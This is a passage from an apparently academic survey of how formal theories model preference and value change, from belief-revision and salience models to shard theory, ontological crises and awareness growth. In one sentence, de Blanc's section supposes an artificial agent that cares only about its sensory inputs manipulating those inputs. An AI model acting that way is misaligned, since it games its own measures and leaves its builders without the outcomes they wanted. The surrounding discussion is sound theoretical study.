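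Sven Ove Hansson developed a theory for such cases, which Grüne-Yanoff defends. It adapts the AGM model of belief change, named after its creators, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Hansson represents an agent by the preference statements that hold for her, such as "Afghan over Bangladeshi", and allows four kinds of change. In revision, the agent adopts a new preference statement, and in contraction she gives one up without necessarily replacing it. Addition brings in a new alternative, such as a newly opened restaurant, and subtraction removes one. In each case, the agent's new preferences should be consistent and otherwise as similar as possible to the old ones.

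The diner can restore consistency by moving the Afghan restaurant to the bottom of her ranking, moving the Chinese one to the top, or turning the whole ranking upside down. Moving either restaurant past the other two reverses two of her preferences. Inverting the ranking reverses all three, so Hansson's rule excludes it. The other two options tie unless the diner has more information. Hansson lets an experience "loosen" some alternatives, so that preferences involving them change first. If a bad meal loosened only the Afghan restaurant, she would move that one.

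Grüne-Yanoff gives several reasons for keeping changes small. It takes effort to work out what consistency requires, and more effort to give up a preference, especially one that involves appetite or addiction. Old preferences may also preserve the results of reasoning that the person has since forgotten. And people need fairly stable preferences to make long-term plans or keep a sense of who they are. These are good reasons not to change without cause. But the argument from past reasoning works only if that reasoning was sound, and someone who absorbed her preferences from a bad upbringing has less reason to preserve them.

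### Preferences with gaps

A diner who has never compared two restaurants may have no preference between them, which is different from being indifferent. Bradley represents such gaps with avatars, which are imagined versions of the agent who disagree with one another. Suppose that in her thirties Ruth is torn between the cello and the wetland. One avatar values a cello evening at 10 and a wetland evening at 5, and the other has these values reversed. Both value television at 0. Ruth prefers one thing to another only if all her avatars do, so she prefers either pursuit to television but has no preference between the two. If she were indifferent between them, any small improvement to the cello evening would make her prefer it. But if a better bow raised its value to 11 for the first avatar and 6 for the second, the avatars would still disagree, and she would still have no preference. Making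 up her mind removes one avatar and leaves her with the other's preferences.

Each avatar has a complete ranking, so this device cannot represent every kind of gap. If all of Ruth's avatars prefer A to B and B to C, they all prefer A to C, so she does too. Hansson's approach can represent someone who holds the first two preferences but has never compared A with C, provided the theorist drops transitivity and requires only that preferences not form a circle.

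Grüne-Yanoff argues that this can affect how someone should revise. Suppose two people prefer A to B and C to B. One also prefers A to C, and the other has no preference between A and C. Both then come to prefer B to A. The person with no preference between A and C only has to reverse her preference between A and B, which leaves her with C over B and B over A. The other person must also give up either A over C or C over B, and the smallest-change rule doesn't determine which.

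### Grüne-Yanoff's objections to Bradley

One of Grüne-Yanoff's four criticisms of Bradley's model is that it is unrealistic, because it begins with new desirabilities for every element of a partition. He gives the example of his favourite lunch place, which has 23 items on its menu. When he notices that his preference between two of them has changed, he doesn't have new desirabilities for all 23.

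He also objects that the model omits an important mechanism of change, which is how reversing one preference affects the others within the partition. If the diner's partition consists of the three restaurants, she has to decide where to rank the Bangladeshi one before she can apply the formula, because the formula just returns the value she entered for each restaurant.

The third criticism is that Bradley's model leaves out relevant information about which new ranking is closest to the old one and about gaps in the old ranking. It therefore gives the diner no reason to reject the complete inversion.

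Finally, Grüne-Yanoff argues that adding a measure of similarity to the model could produce bad advice. One measure counts how many alternatives receive a new desirability. Suppose the diner ranks a fourth restaurant, a Danish one, last. Moving the Afghan restaurant to the bottom changes the desirability of only one alternative, so it counts as a minimal change on this measure, though it reverses three preferences. Another measure, which Bradley suggested to Grüne-Yanoff, adds up how far the desirabilities move. On this measure, swapping the Afghan and Chinese restaurants is a minimal change, though it also reverses three preferences when reversing two would have been enough.

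The first two criticisms seem right. Bradley's formulas carry a change from a partition to other propositions, and somebody has to settle the partition first. But a defender of Bradley could reasonably reject the last criticism's assumption that the number of reversed preferences is the right measure of a change. Suppose the diner values the Afghan restaurant at 10, the Bangladeshi at 9.9 and the Chinese at 0. She could lower the Afghan restaurant to just below 0 or raise the Chinese one to just above 10. She could also invert her ranking by raising the Chinese restaurant to just above 9.9 and lowering the Afghan one to just below 9.9. Each option changes her valuations by about 10 points in total. The inversion reverses an extra preference, but one she hardly cared about. Counting reversals treats that preference as equal to a strong one, because Hansson's model doesn't represent how strong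 preferences are.

Grüne-Yanoff concedes that the AGM approach has gaps too. It lacks the information about degrees of belief and desire that Bradley's model includes, and it has trouble with preferences for things that are only means to an end. It also has no easy way to represent a reason for making a larger change. For example, if the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, someone who has stopped liking one may have good reason to stop liking the other, and inverting the ranking could be correct. Grüne-Yanoff presents his criticisms of the Bayesian model mainly as suggestions for improving it.

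### Commitment and intensity

All these rules take a change as given and determine its consequences. Strohmaier and Messerli also model when an experience is enough to change someone's preferences. They imagine two medical students, Doyle and Paris, who prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. Both experience the death of a patient in the same way and learn nothing new from it about either subject. Doyle then switches to physics, while Paris stays in medicine.

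Strohmaier and Messerli explain the difference by commitment, which measures how hard a preference is to dislodge. Commitment differs from the strength of the preference. A fickle lover can want someone intensely and change his mind within days, while most people have a weak preference for $1,010 over $1,000 that hardly anything could reverse. Doyle's commitment to medicine over physics is 6 and Paris's is 8. The model represents an experience by its intensity and the preferences it suggests. The patient's death suggests preferring physics to medicine with an intensity of 7, which is enough to overcome Doyle's commitment but not Paris's.

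If the new preference conflicts with several old ones, the agent considers every consistent ranking that includes it and, for each, adds up her commitments to the preferences she would have to abandon. She chooses the ranking with the lowest total, and changes only if the intensity of the experience is at least that total. Suppose the diner's commitment to Afghan over Bangladeshi is 5, to Bangladeshi over Chinese 2, and to Afghan over Chinese 3. The total is 5 + 3 = 8 for moving the Afghan restaurant to the bottom, 3 + 2 = 5 for moving the Chinese one to the top, and 10 for inverting the ranking. The first two changes each reverse two preferences, so counting reversals would leave them tied, but the second has the lower total. She should therefore move the Chinese restaurant to the top, provided her recent meals had an intensity of at least 5.

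Strohmaier and Messerli allow for negative commitments to preferences that a person holds only for consistency and would otherwise be glad to lose. They suggest estimating intensity by how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, and commitment by how stable people's preferences are. They admit that accurate measurement would be very hard. Without accurate measurements, the model can explain any outcome, since anyone who changes can be said to have had an experience stronger than her commitments, and anyone who doesn't change, a weaker one. The model also requires intensity and commitment to share a scale, so that the intensity of Doyle's experience of a death can exceed his commitment to medicine.

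Ruth's case raises a different problem for a rule that tests each experience separately. She may have lost her love of the cello over hundreds of dull evenings, none of which was intense enough to overcome her commitment. The rule implies that she would still be playing. The model could avoid this if dull evenings gradually weakened her commitment, but Strohmaier and Messerli give no rule for how commitments change. They also do not explain why an experience suggests one preference and not another. A patient's death might suggest physics to Doyle, but it could equally have suggested medical research. Dietrich and List instead trace such changes to shifts in which features of the options a person finds motivating.

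None of these theories determines whether a change in preferences is an improvement. Bradley proves that generalised conditioning is reversible as long as every member of the partition keeps a positive probability, so the same rule that takes Ruth from the cello to the wetland can take her back. Hansson's rule favours the preferences a person already has, and Strohmaier and Messerli's favours those she is most committed to, but people can be deeply committed to bad preferences. A man who gives up his racism after getting to know a neighbour and a man who becomes a racist after a mugging could both have followed these rules.

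## Utilities built from parts that gain and lose influence

The medical student who switched to physics after a patient's death may always have known that doctors lose patients and have started to mind only when it happened to him. One way to model this change is with a utility function made of parts that can gain or lose influence.

Suppose Ruth has two job offers, one from an insurance firm and one from a wildlife trust. She scores the firm's job 5 for pay, 1 for autonomy and 1 for public benefit, and the trust's job 2, 3 and 4. If only pay and autonomy matter to her, she prefers the firm's job by 6 to 5. If public benefit starts to matter too, she prefers the trust's job by 9 to 7. She knew all six scores from the start, so she changes her mind without learning anything about either job.

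### Adding up attributes

A utility function is additive if

u(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₖ(xₖ),

where x₁ to xₖ are an option's levels on k attributes and each value function vⱼ turns a level on one attribute into a number. In Ruth's case the value functions simply return her scores.

A sum of utilities for separate attributes can represent an agent's preferences only if they are separable: for any group of attributes, the agent's ranking of options that differ only on those attributes does not depend on the levels of the others. For example, the amount of pay Ruth would give up for more autonomy must not depend on how much the job benefits the public. If she values autonomy only in work she believes in, her preferences are not separable. Economists often call this condition independence, but it is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns lotteries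 rather than attributes.

The dinner guest's preference for white wine with fish and red with meat violates separability. If her utility were the sum of a number for the food and a number for the wine, white would need a higher number than red to explain her choice with fish, and a lower one to explain her choice with meat. A theorist can still represent her preferences as a sum by replacing the colour of the wine with a new attribute, whether the wine suits the food. If fish counts for 4 and meat for −4, and a good match for 2 and a bad one for −2, the four sums are 6, 2, −2 and −6, which are her original values.

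Some functions that don't look like sums are also separable. If Ruth ranked jobs by pay multiplied by autonomy, with both scores positive, ranking them by log(pay) + log(autonomy) would give the same order.

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that continuous, separable preferences have an additive utility function if at least three attributes affect them. With only two attributes, such preferences may not have one. For example, someone who ranks jobs by x + y + x²y, where x and y are positive scores for pay and autonomy, always wants more of each, so her ranking on either attribute doesn't depend on the other. Yet no sum v₁(x) + v₂(y) puts the jobs in the same order.

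### Dimensions that become salient

Dietrich and List use additive utility to model preference change without new information. They represent each alternative by its position on several dimensions. At any time, some set S of these dimensions is motivationally salient, meaning that they help shape the agent's preferences. She may know where the alternatives lie on the other dimensions, but this knowledge doesn't affect her preferences. The model gives her one preference ranking for each possible S, although she is normally aware only of the ranking she has now.

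Two axioms connect these rankings:

- If two alternatives are alike on every salient dimension, the agent is indifferent between them.
- If one more dimension becomes salient, this can change her preference between two alternatives only if they differ on that dimension. (The theorem needs only a slightly weaker version.)

Call a dimension effective if it would give the agent at least one strict preference when it alone was salient. Dietrich and List prove that if at least three dimensions are effective, and her preferences are continuous, her rankings satisfy both axioms if and only if there are continuous value functions v₁, …, vₖ such that, for every S, she weakly prefers x to y exactly when

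Σ vⱼ(xⱼ) ≥ Σ vⱼ(yⱼ), with both sums taken over the dimensions j in S.

Rankings built from such sums satisfy the axioms for any number of effective dimensions, but deriving the sums from the axioms (the "only if" direction) requires three.

The proof first shows that the axioms make Ruth's full ranking of jobs separable. Suppose only pay and autonomy are salient for her. By the first axiom, her ranking of two jobs doesn't depend on their levels of public benefit, so we can assume the levels are equal. By the second axiom, making public benefit salient wouldn't change her preference between two jobs that have the same level of it. So her ranking by pay and autonomy alone must agree with her full ranking of jobs with equal public benefit, whatever that level is. The same holds for every other group of dimensions, which is what separability requires. A version of Debreu's theorem strengthened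 by Peter Wakker then supplies the value functions, and the terms for dimensions that aren't salient cancel.

The firm leads the trust by 3 on pay and trails it by 2 on autonomy and 3 on public benefit. These three differences are enough to determine Ruth's preference between the jobs under all eight sets of salient dimensions. If only pay and public benefit are salient, for instance, the jobs tie at 6. The model also predicts that if Ruth would prefer the trust when only autonomy is salient, and also when only public benefit is, she will prefer it when both are.

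It even puts Ruth's old and new preferences on a common scale, which a separate utility function for each age would not do. A theorist can add a constant to any value function, or multiply all of them by the same positive number, but cannot rescale them separately. So pay matters to Ruth exactly as much after the change as before. Someone who doubts the axioms could reply that she now cares less about pay.

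In this model, Ruth's preference can still change when she learns something new. Suppose all three dimensions are salient, and the trust might lose a grant, which would cut its pay score from 2 to −2 and its total from 9 to 5. If Ruth treats the totals as utilities and thinks the grant has an even chance of surviving, the trust's expected utility is 7, the same as the firm's. News that raises the risk to 60% lowers the trust's expected utility to 6.6, so she takes the firm's job. Dietrich and List's theorem for lotteries also allows her attitude to risk to vary with what is salient, unless the axioms apply to lotteries as well as to outcomes that are certain.

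### What the value functions leave out

Because the value functions never change, the model treats a lost love of an activity as a loss of salience. If playing music were a dimension, Ruth at forty would still have her old value function for it, and if it became salient again, she would trade music against pay on the same terms as at twenty. That might be right for someone who has been too busy to think about music, but it fits Ruth less well, since she can hardly remember why it absorbed her.

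A dimension is also either salient or not, so the model cannot represent a taste that fades gradually. Dietrich and List suggest adding degrees of salience. The direction of a dimension cannot change either. If a man who used to dislike noisy streets comes to like them for their noise, the theorist has to say that one dimension, perhaps liveliness, replaced another, perhaps disturbance. This is sometimes a good explanation, but the theorist can explain any reversal this way by inventing a second dimension after the fact.

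Dietrich and List deliberately leave open what makes a dimension salient. It might be an illness, ageing, a vivid experience or another person. For example, a voter might be 1 unit from one party on economic policy and 4 from its rival, but 5 units from the first party on social policy and only 1 from the rival. She votes for the first party if only economics is salient. If social policy becomes salient too, she votes for the rival, because her total distance is then 6 from the first party and 5 from the rival. The political scientist William Riker gave the name "heresthetics" to the art of winning votes by changing the dimensions on which people see an issue.

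Without a theory of salience, an observer can explain either of Ruth's choices by supposing that the right dimensions were salient. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List address this by adding a function from observable contexts, such as a social role or the way someone frames a question, to sets of salient properties. Together with a hypothesis about how the agent weighs those properties, the function yields a definite prediction for each context. Even a partial hypothesis can be tested. For example, the hypothesis that at most three yes-or-no properties are ever salient at once implies that nobody can sort cakes into more than 2³ = 8 ranks, so a person who strictly ranks nine cakes refutes it.

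This shows that a theorist can make the model testable, but the hard part is specifying the function from contexts to salience. Predicting whether Ruth will take the trust's job requires knowing beforehand whether public benefit will be salient when she decides.

### Reasons that interact

The additive model rules out preferences like the dinner guest's unless we redefine the dimensions. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) drops this restriction. Its agent has a set of motivating reasons, which are propositions such as "the food is fish", and a weighing relation, which replaces the value functions and ranks combinations of reasons. She prefers one alternative to another exactly when the weighing relation ranks the motivating reasons true of the first above those true of the second. The guest's weighing relation can rank fish with white wine above fish with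 red, and meat with red above meat with white.

The axioms are similar to those of the additive model, but the second is weaker. New motivating reasons must leave a preference between two alternatives unchanged if the reasons are true of neither. If a new reason is true of both, the preference may change, because the reason may alter the importance of others. Allowing this makes the model longer to describe. With ten reasons, the weighing relation may have to rank up to 1,024 combinations, whereas an additive agent needs only ten weights.

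Additive weighing is a special case, in which each reason has a fixed weight. If "everyone can get health care" has a weight of 2 and "health care is cheap for me" has a weight of 1, someone moved by both reasons prefers universal care that is expensive for her to cheap care that not everyone can get. Philosophers who think reasons work like this are called atomists, and those who think a reason's force depends on which other reasons are present are called holists.

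The weighing relation can be cyclic even if the agent's preferences are never cyclic for a fixed set of reasons. In Dietrich and List's example, a buyer considers a Hummer that is fast and big, a Beetle that is fast and green, and a hybrid that is big and green. Her weighing relation ranks speed over size, size over greenness, and greenness over speed. When all three reasons motivate her, she compares only pairs of properties, because every car has exactly two, and she ranks the pairs consistently. If the market also offered cars with just one of the properties, she would have to rank those consistently too, which would rule out the cycle.

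The circle in her preferences can cost her money if comparing two cars makes salient only the properties on which they differ. The Beetle and the hybrid differ in speed and size, so she prefers the Beetle. The hybrid and the Hummer differ in greenness and speed, so she prefers the hybrid. The Hummer and the Beetle differ in size and greenness, so she prefers the Hummer. A dealer who showed her two cars at a time could charge her for each swap and bring her back to the car she started with.

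Context can affect a choice without changing which properties are salient. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) also allows properties that involve the context itself, such as whether an option conforms to a local social norm. A polite guest may take an apple from a full bowl but leave the last one. Good manners are salient in both cases, but taking an apple is impolite only when it is the last one.

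Dietrich and List sketch three accounts of how a proposition comes to motivate someone. She may need only to have the concept, or to understand vividly what the proposition would involve, or to pay attention to it. A minister who knows that a policy would cause a war might be unmoved until a survivor describes war to her. On this theory, people who agree on all the facts can still discuss which reasons ought to move them.

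The theory therefore lets us judge whether a change of preference is an improvement. For example, a racist who befriends his neighbour stops being moved by a consideration that should never have moved him. But the standard for which reasons are good and how much weight they deserve has to come from outside the theory.

### Weirich on intrinsic utility

In *Intrinsic Utility's Compositionality* (2015), the philosopher Paul Weirich defends the view that the values of parts determine the value of the whole, at least for what a person wants for its own sake. The intrinsic utility of a proposition depends only on what the proposition entails, not on whatever else would probably come with it. If intrinsic utility is compositional, replacing one part of an outcome with another of equal intrinsic utility does not change the intrinsic utility of the whole.

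Jeffrey's desirabilities are not compositional in this sense. White wine and red wine are equally desirable to the dinner guest, but replacing white with red in "fish with white" lowers the desirability from 6 to 2. This happens because a wine's desirability is an average over meals, not a fixed contribution to each one.

Weirich avoids this by starting from basic intrinsic attitudes, which are the desires and aversions that a person doesn't hold because of other intrinsic attitudes. The guest probably has no basic desire for white wine. She wants a pleasant dinner, and how much the wine adds to it depends on the food. When two desires seem to interact, Weirich looks for a more basic desire behind them.

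This is plausible for wine, but if every apparent interaction counts as proof that the desires were not basic, no preference could ever be evidence against compositionality. The search for basic desires might also end with desires for very large wholes. Someone who loves a cathedral for how its parts fit together may have one basic desire for the entire arrangement, in which case compositionality implies nothing about the value of its towers. Compositionality is also a weaker condition than additivity, because multiplying the values of the parts would satisfy it too.

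### Values in the choice of options

All these theories take the list of alternatives as given. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Sara Aronowitz (2024) argues that some of a person's values lie in how they divide up the possibilities. Her example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks separating meat from dairy matters, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself, "should I have meat or dairy?"

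The question can affect what she eats. Even if a cheeseburger would please her most, she may never consider it because it belongs under neither heading, although her explicit values give her no reason to avoid it. If she had asked whether she wanted something spicy, she might have thought of different dishes. In Dietrich and List's terms, being kosher may no longer be a salient property for her, but the old rule still shapes her choice.

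Aronowitz describes such divisions in terms of reinforcement learning. The agent needs a state space, which sorts situations and actions into coarse categories, before it can attach values to them. Two players of the same game can learn different strategies because one tracks only the board and the other also tracks the opponent's winces. For an ideal agent with Jeffrey's desirabilities, how the possibilities are divided doesn't affect an act's desirability. Aronowitz's argument applies to agents that lack the time and computing power to evaluate every possibility separately. Masha's values can change in this way even if her concepts of meat and dairy stay the same, though people sometimes revise their concepts too.

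### Shard theory

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory, an account of where the parts come from and what activates them. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), human values are "shards", influences on decisions that past reinforcement created and that particular contexts activate. Suppose someone tells a joke and her friend smiles. The smile triggers her brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. After many such events, she has a friendship shard, which steers her towards her friends when something reminds her of them. LessWrong's *shard theory* adds that large neural networks might contain shards sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another, which would make the shards more like subagents than terms in a sum.

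A simple way to write the idea down is to score each plan by

Σ aᵢ(c) × bᵢ(plan),

where aᵢ(c) is how active shard i is in context c, and bᵢ says how strongly it favours the plan. Suppose Ruth, in her twenties, has a friendship shard that gives 10 to going out and 0 to practising, and a music shard that does the reverse. When a friend rings, their activations are 0.9 and 0.3, so going out wins by 9 to 3. When she is alone with the cello in view, they are 0.2 and 0.8, and practising wins by 8 to 2. This resembles Dietrich and List's model with degrees of salience, except that learning can also change the bᵢ or create new shards.

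But the formula is only an illustration. Pope and Turner present the theory in words and don't specify how to identify a shard, how activation depends on context, or whether the shards' influences are additive. The theory has no counterpart to Dietrich and List's axioms, so nobody can say which patterns of choice would refute it.

Reinforcement learning, on which the theory draws, does have exact rules. In Q-learning, Aronowitz's example, the agent stores a number for each action in each state. After acting, it moves the number part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. For example, if the stored number is 4, the reward is 10 and no further action follows, moving a tenth of the way gives 4.6. These numbers estimate future reward. Shard theorists think that a trained agent may come to care about friends or music rather than reward itself,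 and the Q-learning rule doesn't determine which of these it will care about.

In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope discusses whether superhuman AI will pursue one coherent goal or have "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". Some people sympathetic to shard theory argue that strong coherence, meaning behaviour that closely approximates maximising one fixed utility function, is unnatural for learned agents. Evolution and machine training both keep whatever has worked in the situations that came up, so they tend to produce many habits of thought, each tied to particular circumstances. Nobody knows how to install a permanent goal directly in a sophisticated system.

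This is a good reason not to assume that training produces a single fixed utility function, but it doesn't show that a learned agent would stay incoherent. Shards that work against each other waste effort, so further training might favour those that cooperate. People seem better than other animals at overriding an impulse to follow a plan, which suggests that greater intelligence can bring more coherence. Defenders of the argument reply that cooperation between shards doesn't give them fixed weights, since each context still activates them differently.

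The dispute also depends on what counts as a fixed function. Suppose an agent pays to swap its guitar for a bicycle whenever it is at work, and to swap back whenever it is at home. A theorist can keep one fixed function by treating the place as part of the outcome, as with wine at home and wine in a bar. The theorist can test that explanation by asking the agent, while it is at home, what it wants to have at work tomorrow. If it chooses the bicycle, its preferences about what to have in each place are consistent. If it would pay to make sure it still has the guitar, its values themselves depend on where it is.

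## When the concepts that values refer to are revised

Once the ecologist tells Ruth that her marsh was dry meadow before the miller built his dam, her utility function may no longer apply to the site. Suppose it assigned 1 to "the site is in its natural state" and 0 to "the site is spoiled". The function is defined only for those two descriptions, and Ruth now describes the site as an artificial marsh two centuries old, which is neither of them.

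In 2025, Richard Ngo turned this problem into a general objection to expected utility theory. He argued that the theory treats beliefs and goals as separate, but agents represent both using the same concepts, so a change in the concepts changes both. He thinks agents learn reusable concepts best through deep learning, in which the lower layers of a neural network represent simple concepts and the higher layers build complex ones out of them. Ruth's concept of restoration is similarly built from simpler ones, such as "native plant". If she decides that plants the miller introduced aren't native, she changes both what she believes about the site and what she is trying to do when she weeds it.

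### Carrying utilities into a new model

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) is the best-known attempt at a rule for carrying utilities from old concepts to new ones. An agent's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to describe the world and state its goals. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new ontology in which its old goal may not be well defined. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and might not appear at all.

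An agent could avoid such crises by caring only about its own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it holds. De Blanc rejects this option because people who build an agent want it to change the world, and an agent that cares only about its inputs may manipulate those inputs instead.

His method starts with an old model and a new one, each with a finite number of states. In both models, actions move the world from state to state with certain probabilities, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. The utility function U covers only the old states. De Blanc then looks for a map φ, which matches each new state to the old states with various probabilities, and defines the new utilities as

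U₁(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U(old state).

Suppose Ruth's new model has three states: marsh, damp meadow and dry meadow. Judging by the herons and reeds, she maps them to the old "natural state" with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The marsh is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the damp meadow 0.5 and the dry meadow 0.1, so she keeps the marsh. But if she goes by the site's history, the probabilities might be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The dry meadow is then worth 0.9, and she should drain the marsh. Her old utilities are 1 and 0 in both cases and give her no reason to choose one map over the other, so what she should now want depends mostly on which map she uses.

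The 0.5 for the damp meadow is also a value judgement. It means that Ruth should be indifferent between a damp meadow and a coin toss between her old best and worst outcomes. It doesn't reflect uncertainty about the site, since she may know exactly what is there. Because each new utility is an average of old ones, no map can make a newly discovered state better than the best outcome she had imagined before, or worse than the worst.

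De Blanc chooses φ to make the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible after translation. He adds a second map, from old states to new ones. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back, it should get something close to the new model's prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc scores each mismatch with a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and picks the pair of maps with the smallest total.

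He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers that there are five. A simple search program found several maps that it could not improve by small changes. The best map from ten runs matched the new right-hand end to the old one with near certainty, so the agent still goes to the end. It matched the new middle square to the old second and third squares with probabilities of about 0.503 and 0.496. An agent that wanted to stand on the second square would therefore value the new middle square about half as much as its goal.

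The method works well here because the ends of the corridor look different from the other squares. But suppose an old model includes two states, "my friend is happy" and "my friend is pretending to be happy", which produce the same observations and respond to actions in the same way. Swapping them in the map leaves the total error unchanged, so de Blanc's criterion scores a map that preserves the agent's concern for its friend the same as one that reverses it. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

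### Values that refer to a person's own model

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth describes a related difficulty for any machine meant to help a person. People's values mostly concern latent variables, which are things they infer rather than observe directly, such as trees or a friend's happiness. They want the friend to be happy, not just to seem happy. Yet "happiness" is a variable in their own model of the world, and it may not correspond to anything outside that model.

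Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. A machine cannot make ghosts happy if there are none, and convincing her that they are happy isn't what she wanted. The machine will make bad predictions if it reasons with her model of the world, but the variables that her values depend on may not be defined in a better model.

The machine could avoid the question by showing people pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the pictures. But people would mark down a world with mass graves in the news and might not notice one where the killings went unreported, so the machine could conclude that they prefer unreported killings. It could instead ask them to rank its possible actions, but they may not be able to foresee the results, and their concepts may not cover some actions at all, just as a premodern person's would not have covered genetic engineering.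 Watching what people choose is also insufficient, because they can care about strangers whose lives they will never affect.

Wentworth thinks that some concepts refer to real patterns. An alien with a very different model could still arrive at the concept of a tree, since examining one tree reveals a lot about others. The same is true of herons, so a map based on prediction should carry Ruth's concern for herons into almost any better model. "Restoration" is less likely to carry over, because someone could predict everything that will happen on the site without using the concept.

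### Rescuing the utility function

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposes in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* that if something a person values turns out to be made of something else, she should by default value the second thing as she valued the first. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, and scientists then proved that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing particles doesn't feel warm, so someone might conclude that the world contains no real warmth and is worse than she thought. Yudkowsky replies that the scientists have discovered only what warmth is made of. This doesn't settle whether she should go on valuing it, but he thinks she should.

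The default gives no clear answer when one concept turns out to cover two things. If people had valued the heat of fires and the heat of chili peppers as a single thing, they would have to decide whether both should keep that value. The default also needs an exception for theories built on factual mistakes. Someone who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that caloric made warmth good, can go back to how she felt about warmth before she adopted the theory. She should not start valuing whatever most resembles caloric, such as electricity.

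Ruth could likewise go back to the pleasure she took in herons before she had any idea of restoring a site. But it is unclear how far back a person should go. Yudkowsky notes that the belief that God created all souls equal helped bring about opposition to slavery. Someone who stopped believing in God and discarded every moral view that grew out of that belief might wrongly discard her opposition to slavery.

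An agent that has stopped caring about warmth and one that values the motion of particles are both consistent, so consistency can't decide between them. Yudkowsky addresses a confused person who is neither yet, and appeals to her intuition that it would be odd to end up valuing nothing. His argument is persuasive for heat, where the old and new concepts match almost perfectly. For restoration, it gives Ruth a reason to look for a good match but no criterion for what makes one good. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* suggests that an agent can repair its goal when one part fails only if it has a representation of how the parts fit together.

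### Utility without complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI researcher Abram Demski attributes part of the trouble to the standard view of what utility functions apply to. In this view, which he calls "reductive utility", a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function is a computable rule that assigns each world a number. If Ruth values herons, her utility function must include a procedure for finding herons among the particles, and someone has to rewrite the function whenever physicists revise their theory of particles.

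Demski prefers Jeffrey's framework, which assigns utilities to propositions (Demski calls them events). The framework doesn't require complete worlds, which would be events so specific that nobody could add detail to them. Ruth can value "herons nest here" without any view about quarks. If she later learns about quarks, she adds propositions about them and keeps the ones she had.

The change also allows some preferences that a computable function of worlds cannot represent. Suppose an agent gets 10 for pressing a button on any day it likes and −10 if it never presses it. No program can calculate the utility of a history in which the agent never presses the button, because however many days the program checks, the agent might still press it later. But the agent can calculate its expected utility from probabilities. Suppose it assigns probability 0.4 to pressing on the first day, 0.2 to the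 second, 0.2 to some later day and 0.2 to never. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If the first day passes without a press, the probability of never pressing rises to 0.2 / 0.6, or one in three, and the expected utility falls to about 3.3. The agent therefore presses the button at once, which gives it a utility of 10.

A reviewer of Demski's essay agrees that changes of ontology are a real problem but thinks this framework offers at most a hint of a solution. It doesn't specify the language in which an agent forms its propositions or how observations should change their desirabilities. Ruth's case supports the reviewer. Suppose she cares only whether the site is restored, and values "restored" at 1 and "not restored" at 0. By Jeffrey's desirability axiom, a damp meadow is then worth

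1 × p(restored | damp meadow) + 0 × p(not restored | damp meadow).

If Ruth thinks a damp meadow is 50% likely to count as restored, it is worth 0.5. This is de Blanc's formula with her conditional probabilities in place of his map. She already knows the plants, the water level and the history, so she couldn't find out whether 0.5 is right by observing the site further.

### When new possibilities appear

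Economists and philosophers have studied a milder kind of change, called awareness growth, in which an agent thinks of possibilities that had never occurred to her. Columbus could have considered losing ships, turning back or reaching India, but not finding a continent he had never heard of. Bayes' rule cannot account for awareness growth because it only updates the probabilities of possibilities the agent is already aware of.

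In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) build the list of states from acts and consequences. Each state specifies the consequence of every act, so two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number of states to 3² = 9. Discovering a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two.

Karni and Vierø link the agent's old and new preferences by two main assumptions. Her ranking of lotteries over the old consequences stays the same, and so does her ranking of acts that differ only in the old states. So the old consequences keep their utilities and the old states keep their relative probabilities. They call this "reverse Bayesianism" because probability moves from the old states to the new ones in proportion, the opposite of what happens when an agent rules something out.

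Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to plant willows. She thinks they will thrive with probability 0.6, which has a utility of 10 for her, or die with probability 0.4, which has a utility of −5. Planting therefore has an expected utility of 4, compared with 0 for not planting. Then a friend mentions that willows might attract beavers, a possibility she had not considered. If she gives this a probability of 0.2, the other two probabilities fall to 0.48 and 0.32, still in a ratio of 3 to 2. The expected utility of planting is now 3.2 + 0.2u, where u is the utility of having beavers.

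Some of Ruth's preferences survive. She is still indifferent between not planting and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of thriving willows and a two-in-three chance of dead ones. Her preference for planting survives only if u is above −16. The theory determines neither u nor the 0.2. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't specify where an agent's first probabilities come from either. That is a fair defence of the rule for beliefs, but Ruth still has to evaluate beavers for herself.

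### Doubts about the rule

The first assumption is restrictive, because thinking of a new outcome can change how a person feels about the old ones. Suppose Ruth at twenty had never imagined working on a wetland. When the idea occurred to her, it might have made evenings with the cello seem less attractive compared with evenings in front of the television. Karni and Vierø's agent cannot respond in this way.

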